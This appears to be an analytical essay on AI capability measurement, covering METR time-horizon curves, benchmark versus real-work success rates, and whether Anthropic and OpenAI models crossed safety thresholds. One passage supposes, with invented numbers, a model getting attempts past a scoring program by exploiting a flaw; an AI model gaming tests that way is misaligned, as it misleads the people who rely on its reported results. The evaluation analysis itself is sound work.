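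METR read the 27 minutes off a fitted logistic curve, so the figure can't show which curve shape is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises later work by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter that equals 1 when the rate of failure is constant. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, so their success rate drops more slowly on long tasks than Ord's curve predicts. Ord accepted this in February 2026 and wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". The data therefore favour a curve with a longer tail, like METR's logistic curve.

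The success rate can fall more slowly as tasks get longer even if surviving the first hour of a task does not make a system less likely to fail in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. The success rate halves with every hour of length on hard tasks, and with every 16 hours on easy ones. The overall success rate is then 73% at one hour, 58% at two, 45% at four and 36% at eight. It falls by about a fifth between one hour and two, and by about a fifth between four hours and eight, a stretch four times as long. The rate of failure is constant on both kinds of task, but nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the easy ones.

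Zhao proves that this problem is general. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a logistic curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is under a tenth, so we can't tell from its curve which of these happens.

Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, a model should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. In METR's data, the leading models often succeeded on both runs more frequently than that. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any model, and evidence of a rising one for the five leading models in the original data. On the newer suite, the result depended on whether the human times were measured or estimated.

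A rising failure rate could mean that mistakes accumulate during a long job, or that difficulty for an AI increases faster than the time a person needs. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because nobody ran the same task at several lengths. The analysis is a preprint by one author, AI assistants produced much of its mathematics and code, and it relies on assumptions about the runs that the data can't confirm.

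### Half the attempts or half the tasks

A benchmark success rate of 50% can mean that a model has an even chance of solving each task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires several attempts at each task, because a single attempt at each gives a score of about 50% in both.

| Result on a randomly chosen task | Even chance on every task | Half always solved, half never |
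|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 97% | 50% |
| All five succeed | 3% | 50% |

METR's data are closer to the right-hand column than the averages suggest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each model's repeated attempts at each task and found that the attempts either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if every task of a given length had the same success rate and the attempts were independent.

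Zhao also reports a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On the original suite, this length was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If models either always or never solved a given task, the two lengths would be the same. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a model would need an 84% success rate per attempt to have a 50% chance of four successes in a row. Opus 4.5's curve reaches 84% at about 17 minutes, which is 17 times shorter than its 50% horizon. On the steeper curves that Zhao estimates for o3 and GPT-5, the length would be between four and five times shorter. The observed average of 2.33 is well below what equal difficulty would produce on any of these curves.

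These differences between tasks also make the 80% horizon ambiguous. As tasks get longer, the average success rate across easy and hard tasks falls more gradually than the success rate on a task of typical difficulty, because some short tasks are unusually hard and some long ones unusually easy. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss fitted a model that includes this variation and found that including it changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Opus 4.5 may therefore be very reliable on a typical 27-minute task but average only 80% because it can't do a few tasks of that length at all.

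A company with one recurring job learns more from a few trials on that job than from the model's time horizon. Extra attempts help when failures are due to chance and someone can recognise a good result, but they help little if the model lacks a skill the job requires.

### The choice of 50%

Whether a 50% success rate is a sensible standard depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A commenter on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus, argues that a system that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would be transformative in research, where a person checks the output and discards what doesn't work, but disastrous in a product whose output goes straight to customers. The commenter estimates that unsupervised commercial use requires 95% to 99.9% reliability, depending on the field.

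METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 80% horizons alongside the 50% ones. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox answers the objection to the 50% bar by noting that the 80% horizons also grow exponentially. This is a good defence of the claim that progress has been fast, because the growth doesn't depend on the lower bar. It doesn't help a company that needs a 95% success rate, because the 95% horizon can grow as fast as the 50% horizon and still be far shorter. For Opus 4.5, the 95% horizon is about 2 minutes on the logistic curve and 21 minutes assuming a constant failure rate.

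Another reason to prefer the 50% horizon is that it can be measured more accurately than horizons at higher success rates. If a faulty scoring program made 1% of tasks impossible to pass, whatever their length, the 50% horizon on Opus 4.5's curve would shorten by about 3% and the 80% horizon by about 8%. There would be no 99% horizon, because the model couldn't reach 99% even on the shortest tasks. Measuring such high reliability would take hundreds of carefully checked tasks of similar length, but METR's suite has 228 tasks ranging from seconds to many hours.

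The 50% success threshold is useful for comparing models over the years, but someone deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised needs to know whether it can do the specific task as reliably as the task requires.

### Whether length stands for difficulty

Converting ability into hours works only if longer tasks are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty and length were strongly related across the whole suite, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

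They replaced METR's straight line, which relates the log-odds of success to the logarithm of task length, with a flexible curve. Their estimates predicted unseen results better on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The flat stretch also makes an 80% horizon, such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, harder to estimate precisely, because a small change in the results can move the horizon a long way where success barely changes with length.

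Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on this suite, even where the hours on its axis are inaccurate. As with the ECI, the fit does not use release dates, so the exponential trend comes from the results.

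Outside software, how long a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR researchers, who found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model succeeds about as often on ten-minute tasks as on ten-hour ones, its success rate may still be 50% at some length, but knowing that length helps little in predicting which tasks the model can do.

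### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR's longest tasks take humans about 30 hours, and the best models have moved close to that limit. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours, with an upper end more than twice the length of the longest tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original study, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

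A gradual curve makes this uncertainty worse. With Opus 4.5's slope, a success rate of 60% instead of 50% at a given task length means the horizon is twice as long. In a hypothetical suite with 20 tasks of that length, solving 12 instead of 10 would double the result. The Decoder reports that METR considered the upper limit for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, to be mostly noise from limited data.

For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours", because the model completes most of the tasks METR can test it on. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as completing "some tasks" that would take people roughly 16 hours, but a model with a much shorter horizon could do that. Opus 4.5, for example, completes an estimated third of 16-hour tasks, based on the logistic curve. A lower bound can't show how much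 better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, or whether the growth of horizons has changed, which matters for [forecasts](#) that extend the trend.

The treatment of cheating can have as large an effect as the choice of tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It passes 50 honestly, fails 30, and gets the other 20 past the scoring program by exploiting a flaw in it. The tester has three options:

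| Treatment of the 20 attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon, with the slope of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | 19 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 34 hours |

When a model cheats on some tasks, counting those attempts as failures is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how often the model does the job. Leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. A time horizon for a model that often cheats means little unless the tester states how those attempts were counted.

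The move to the current suite offers a limited check on these estimates. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models on it, and the new values generally fell within the old intervals. This shows that the results hold after a change of software and the addition of new tasks. The re-estimation isn't an independent replication, because the two suites share 155 tasks by Zhao's count.

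### Judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

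The update also covers tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A time horizon can't summarise results like these. If a model never produces a useful evaluation, its success rate is zero and there is no 50% point to fit. Yet the task might take a researcher only an afternoon, well within the 16 hours that the best models had reached on software tasks. What we can conclude from the zero depends on the judges, who would need to score people's designs under the same conditions to measure the gap between the model and people.

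The contrast may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer. METR's original tasks also had to be ones that software could score. The suite therefore covered the kind of work that developers could train models to do most effectively, and its time horizons probably overstate what the same models can do on work of equal length that needs a person's judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Success rates can be modest even on research work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October.

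## From benchmark results to success on real work

OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks looks low beside METR's chart, which puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early in the year, at about four hours. Both results could hold for equally capable models, because the tasks are different. Commentators often overlook this difference when they convert an ECI score into a time horizon and then treat the horizon as the length of job a model can handle.

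### From index points to hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting ECI points into time horizons. Among the models in METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, which is close to the recent pace, the horizon would double every four months and be eight times as long after a year.

Past growth in the horizons roughly fits this rule. On the chart Naam reproduces, the 80% horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, or about 12 doublings. If the ECI has risen by 15 points a year since April 2024, Epoch's finding of a 90% acceleration implies that it rose by about 8 points a year before then. At those two rates, the rule gives about 13 doublings over the same six years.

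A close fit is unsurprising because both measures summarise test results. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks. The rule therefore links one set of tests to another and contains no information about work outside them. It is also sensitive to small errors in the number of ECI points per doubling. A year's gain of 15 points makes the horizon eight times as long if a doubling takes five points, 13 times if it takes four, and less than six times if it takes six.

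In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, used the same approach in spring 2026 to predict the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. He started from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which he thinks contains more programming and multi-step tasks than Epoch's. He predicted about 40 hours for 50% success and 6 hours for 80%. METR's chart shows four hours for 80%, which suggests that his estimate was too high by half, an error equivalent to about three ECI points. METR's longest tasks are too short to check his 40-hour estimate.

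More recently, according to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. Naam quotes this range without a success rate, so "can complete" could mean succeeding 50% or 80% of the time. At 50%, the range would be no improvement on Todd's spring estimate for Mythos Preview. At 80%, it would be five to seven times his earlier estimate for that rate, which fits a rising trend better. The difference is large for anyone planning to hand over a week's work.

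### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take and left out those whose outcome was unclear. Unlike METR's tasks, these are whatever the researchers chose to delegate, and all the human times are estimates.

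The September success rates also include tasks in which people helped. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This could be true even if the system has a low success rate without help, because the claim includes no success rate and the person directing the system does part of the work.

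The first two rows of the table show the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own, as reported in OpenAI's November update. The other rows come from drawing a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two rates, placing each group's tasks at the geometric mean of the group's limits (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
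| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon on the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon on the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizons are rough because they are less than an eighth as long as the shorter group of tasks. Rounding in the published percentages can move each of them by several minutes. The 50% horizon for October is more reliable because it is close to a task length with a measured success rate of 46%.

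Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests for code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A team that mostly needs new serving code can expect a much lower success rate than the average for tasks of the same length.

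According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it gives no rate of growth. In the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

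### A gap of five doublings

Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI estimate upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He finds that the horizons the ECI would predict are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predictions of roughly nine hours and six hours. He also calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than 100 times.

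A factor of 33 is about five doublings (2<sup>5</sup> = 32). If horizons on real work double every four months, as the ECI rule implies for benchmarks, models will take about 20 months to reach the horizons on real work that the ECI predicts for today. With the factor of 41, they would take about a month longer.

Whether the gap stays constant matters more than how large it is now. The table starts from Naam's 16 minutes for real work and the 8.8 hours that his factor of 33 implies for the benchmark. It shows how long each horizon would take to reach a working week and a working year at 80% success. The eight-month doubling time in the last column is invented.

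| Length of task | Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 9 months | 29 months | 58 months |
| 2,000 hours | 31 months | 51 months | 103 months |

When both horizons double every four months, real work reaches each milestone 20 months after the benchmark, so a forecaster can correct the benchmark trend by adding that delay to every date. If the real-work horizon doubles every eight months instead, the delay is about four years for the working-week milestone and six for the working-year milestone. The ratio between the two horizons grows from 33 to 93 in the first year. No fixed correction to the benchmark trend would then give the right dates, so a forecaster would need a separate trend for real work.

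Naam thinks the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The fitted curves above support this at 80% success, where the horizon doubles every 19 months. At 50% success it doubles every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. These rates differ because the October curve is flatter than the March one. If both curves had the same slope, the rise in success would correspond to a doubling every three and a half months at either level.

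These rates are best compared with OpenAI's own progress on benchmarks. Its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. By the five-point rule, that pace would double the 80% horizon every 3.7 months. OpenAI's published rates therefore support a large gap at 80% success but are weak evidence that the gap is growing.

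Changes in what researchers delegate make the growth even harder to measure. The same article reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. OpenAI's success rates are 79% for requests to monitor training runs and 25% for requests for serving code. If, hypothetically, 20% of requests were for monitoring and 80% for serving code, the average would be 36%. If the two kinds of request became equally common, the average would rise to 52% even though the agents were no better at either. But OpenAI also says its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work. If this work is harder than older tasks of the same length, the success rates will understate how much the agents have improved.

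### Why models do worse at work than on tests

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* raised this puzzle before OpenAI's data came out, asking why models with one-hour horizons had not automated more everyday work when most emails take less than an hour to write. Epoch thought that people might be underusing the systems, but that this was only part of the answer. METR's own researchers have offered several other explanations.

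Part of the gap may be a difference in units. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster, by an estimate Naam cites. If a job takes METR's programmers an hour and an expert six minutes, a model that can do it has a horizon ten times as long on METR's scale as on the expert's. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such an expert, this could account for up to 3.3 of the five doublings. That would leave a factor of about three, or seven months at one doubling every four months. However, OpenAI's times are estimates by a classifier, and their accuracy matters as much as whose working speed they represent.

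Unclear or impossible requests are another cause. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible. The agents' October success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39% instead of 46% and 35%, and the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. The 50% horizon would rise by only about a third. Naam already adjusts for impossible tasks, so they can't explain the factor of 33 unless his adjustment is too small.

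Nathan Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to predict effects on real jobs. He draws on five differences between these tasks and real work that METR listed in the original study. The tasks are scored automatically, the model doesn't have to work with or against other agents, few tasks limit its resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings seldom change unless the model changes them. METR's researchers also rated the tasks for "messiness", using 16 such features, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

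Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result. It shows that success on tidy tasks overstates success on messy ones, but it comes from the original study, whose models are now well over a year old. The 30% average also depends on how long the messy tasks are. If messier tasks tend to be longer, some of the failures are due to length, which the time horizon already takes into account. Isolating the effect of messiness would require comparing tidy and messy tasks of equal length.

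He also objects to how METR measured human times. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its largest collection has 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three for each task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, but it also offered bonuses for quick success, and the net effect on the times is unclear. If the measured times are all too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is correct. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time too.

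Public solutions could raise success rates directly, because a model may have memorised some of them. About a third of the tasks in the full version of that collection have solutions on the internet, where developers gather training data. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 families of related tasks that METR used, and found public solutions for 11 and public tasks without solutions for another 10. The count doesn't measure how often models memorised answers or how much this lengthened any horizon.

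These objections justify caution about the hours on METR's chart, but Witkin goes too far in saying that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about AI's effect on work. OpenAI's agents also improved quickly on tasks that METR had no part in choosing. Benchmark forecasts have been too low as well as too high. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, but she judged her forecast much too conservative.

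METR has also tested what automatic scoring misses. Its *Progress Report* (2025) announced a study of how success on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, carries over to practical usefulness. On this benchmark, a model proposes a change to an existing project and succeeds if the change passes software tests. In practice, the project's maintainers have to approve the change, and they also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR found that only about half of the changes that passed the tests were good enough to accept. One review of Kwa and colleagues' original time-horizon paper calls this follow-up cautionary.

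If maintainers accept about half of the changes that pass the tests, a model that passes on a hypothetical 70% of tasks would have its work accepted on about 35%. The effect on a time horizon could be greater. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, even a model that always passed the tests would succeed only half the time, so no model could have an 80% horizon. Estimating a time horizon for acceptable code would therefore require maintainers' verdicts on short and long tasks separately. It would also require their verdicts on human-written code, since they reject some of that too.

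Rejected code can still be useful if repairing it takes a programmer less time than writing it from scratch. The review of Kwa and colleagues predicts that models will succeed at half of month-long tasks within five years wherever a reliable automatic check exists, but notes that most software work has no such check. Companies can sometimes create one, for instance by writing thorough tests before they hand over a task. The benchmark result is then a better guide to what they will get, although they also have to count the time people spend writing the tests.

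## Whether a system has already passed a threshold

A developer often has to decide on safeguards before it knows exactly what its model can do. Its safety policy may require stronger protection once a model passes a threshold. The model either has passed it or hasn't, but test results are noisy, so evaluators can usually give only a probability that it has, just as a coach might say there is a 60% chance that a jumper can already clear a height she hasn't tried.

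Measurement error can leave doubt about whether a system has passed a threshold, and more data reduces that doubt. The test may also be a poor proxy for the ability of concern, which only a different test can resolve. If the threshold itself is vague, someone has to decide what its words mean.

All three doubts affected Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* reports that people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and that Anthropic had set the threshold for significant risk at five times. A repeat with other participants would have given a somewhat different number. The quality of a plan is only a proxy, because someone could write a good plan and still fail to carry it out. Nobody outside the company could tell why it had set the threshold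 at five. The group without the model scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or no model could have reached the threshold.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Evaluators use a rule-out test to show that a system lacks an ability. They make the test easy enough that any system with the ability should pass, so a failure is strong evidence that the system lacks it, provided the evaluators tried hard to elicit the system's best performance. A rule-in test is hard enough that a system without the ability should almost never pass.

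Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think it 20% likely that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the rule-out test 95% of the time and the rule-in test 50% of the time. A model without it passes them 40% and 2% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities after a single test:

| Result | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
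| Fails the rule-out test | 2% |
| Passes the rule-out test | 37% |
| Fails the rule-in test | 11% |
| Passes the rule-in test | 86% |

If a model passes the rule-out test, the company can say only that it "cannot rule out" the ability. In this example, the model probably still lacks the ability, since many harmless models pass the same test. A model that passes the rule-in test has the ability or something very close to it.

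Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. If 90% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the probability that a model has the ability only from 20% to 21%. The company still can't rule the ability out, but now because it has no useful test.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not settle whether it had passed the threshold for the company's AI Safety Level 3. At that level, a model can substantially help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain dangerous weapons. According to Forecasting AI Futures, the model seems to have exceeded the rule-in mark on one virology task and stayed below it on the others. Anthropic said that it had clearly ruled out Level 3 risks for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. It applied the Level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without finding that the model had passed the threshold.

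### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model could reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level for cybersecurity.

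The August statement said that passing the threshold could not be ruled out, while the September statement gave a classification. Along with that classification, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version it released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests.

Astra's label could have changed without Astra becoming more capable in those 25 days. A company can move a model from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" because a rule-in test came out positive, or because it stops waiting for such a test and decides that the remaining doubt is enough. With the invented numbers above, the probability that the model has the ability would be 86% in the first case and could be as low as 37% in the second. Readers can't tell from the label alone which case applies. The words "many" and "well-defended" add more doubt because they are vague. For example, a model that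 broke into three of 20 well-defended systems could be judged above or below the threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold: two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, includes a threshold for the speed of its research called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the two conditions in the July 2026 edition. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

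On this wording, the factor of two applies to all of the acceleration, whatever its cause. AI's role is a separate condition and only has to be plausible. Because the wording includes "or expects", Anthropic could also cross the threshold on the basis of a forecast, before the measured speed-up reaches two.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The private version of the report was even less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two.

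METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but someone who read "roughly two" would put the chance of a crossing near one half, while someone who read "less than two" might put it near zero.

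Benzinga describes the August finding as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while the threshold in Cotra's paraphrase is a comparison with the past. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose research without AI would have slowed to 90% of its earlier pace because the easy ideas had run out. A company progressing at 1.9 times the earlier pace would then be below the threshold of two, even though it was progressing about 2.1 times as fast as it would have without AI.

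### Eleven weeks inside the company

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself.

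The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

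Readers can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

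METR gives two ranges that are easy to confuse. The first, 1.5 to 2.8, is the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark estimate. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The second, 1.3 to 3, is the team's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence. METR attached no percentage to this second range, but said it "would not be surprised" by a true value near either end.

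Capability has no natural unit, so the choice of scale adds more uncertainty than the confidence interval shows. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

### The chance that the speed-up exceeds two

A best estimate and an interval are enough for a rough probability. Speed-ups multiply, so it makes sense to work with their logarithms and to assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale. If *m* is the best estimate and the 95% interval runs from *a* to *b*, then

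*s* = (ln *b* − ln *a*) / 3.92

chance of exceeding 2 = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln *m*) / *s*)

*s* is the standard deviation on the log scale, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so for *m* = 1.9 and a range of 1.3 to 3, *s* is 0.213. The threshold is then 0.24 standard deviations above the best estimate, and the chance of exceeding it is 40%.

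| Best estimate | Range treated as a 95% interval | Chance that the speed-up exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9, from the benchmarks | 1.5 to 2.8 | 37% |
| 2.05, the middle of that range on a log scale | 1.5 to 2.8 | 56% |
| 1.9, from the benchmarks | 1.3 to 3 | 40% |
| 1.97, the middle of that range on a log scale | 1.3 to 3 | 48% |
| 2, METR's overall judgement | Any range centred on 2 | 50% |

The first two rows use the same published interval, but their probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half because the estimate of 1.9 is not in the middle of that interval. A symmetrical bell curve therefore can't fit both the estimate and the interval. The third and fourth rows treat METR's looser range as a 95% interval. If it covers only 80% of the probability, the 40% in the third row becomes 44%. The probability rises because the best estimate is just under the threshold, so extra uncertainty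 pushes the probability towards one half.

These calculations cover only measurement error, and they simplify by treating a confidence interval as the probability that the true value lies within it. Doubts about the proxy and the wording can change the result much more.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share; one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

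If the speed-up is 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9 of the old rate. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7. A stricter reader could take Anthropic's second condition to mean that AI alone must double the pace. The total speed-up would then have to reach 2.25, since 80% of the extra 1.25 is 1. With the range of 1.3 to 3 treated as before, the chance of that is 21% to 27%. The estimated chance therefore depends more on how one reads the condition than on which of METR's two ranges one uses.

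Staff reports seem to show a far larger effect. In informal polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. Brinsa objects that employees can feel 12 times as productive without improving models 12 times as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still have to wait for a training run.

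Cotra explains how a twelvefold gain in personal productivity could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If methods supply half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Finding new methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these two equal weight, tripling the pace of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold gain, with wide uncertainty.

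Her result is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. The simple model could easily be off by a factor of two, and people judge their own speed poorly. METR (2026) warned in a February update on its productivity research that developers' reports of very large speed-ups can be quite unreliable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, citing, among other reasons, the small sample and framing of a staff survey.

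### The case that Anthropic has crossed the line, and the case that it hasn't

Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In a filing for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez reported that a later filing says the company has crossed it, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

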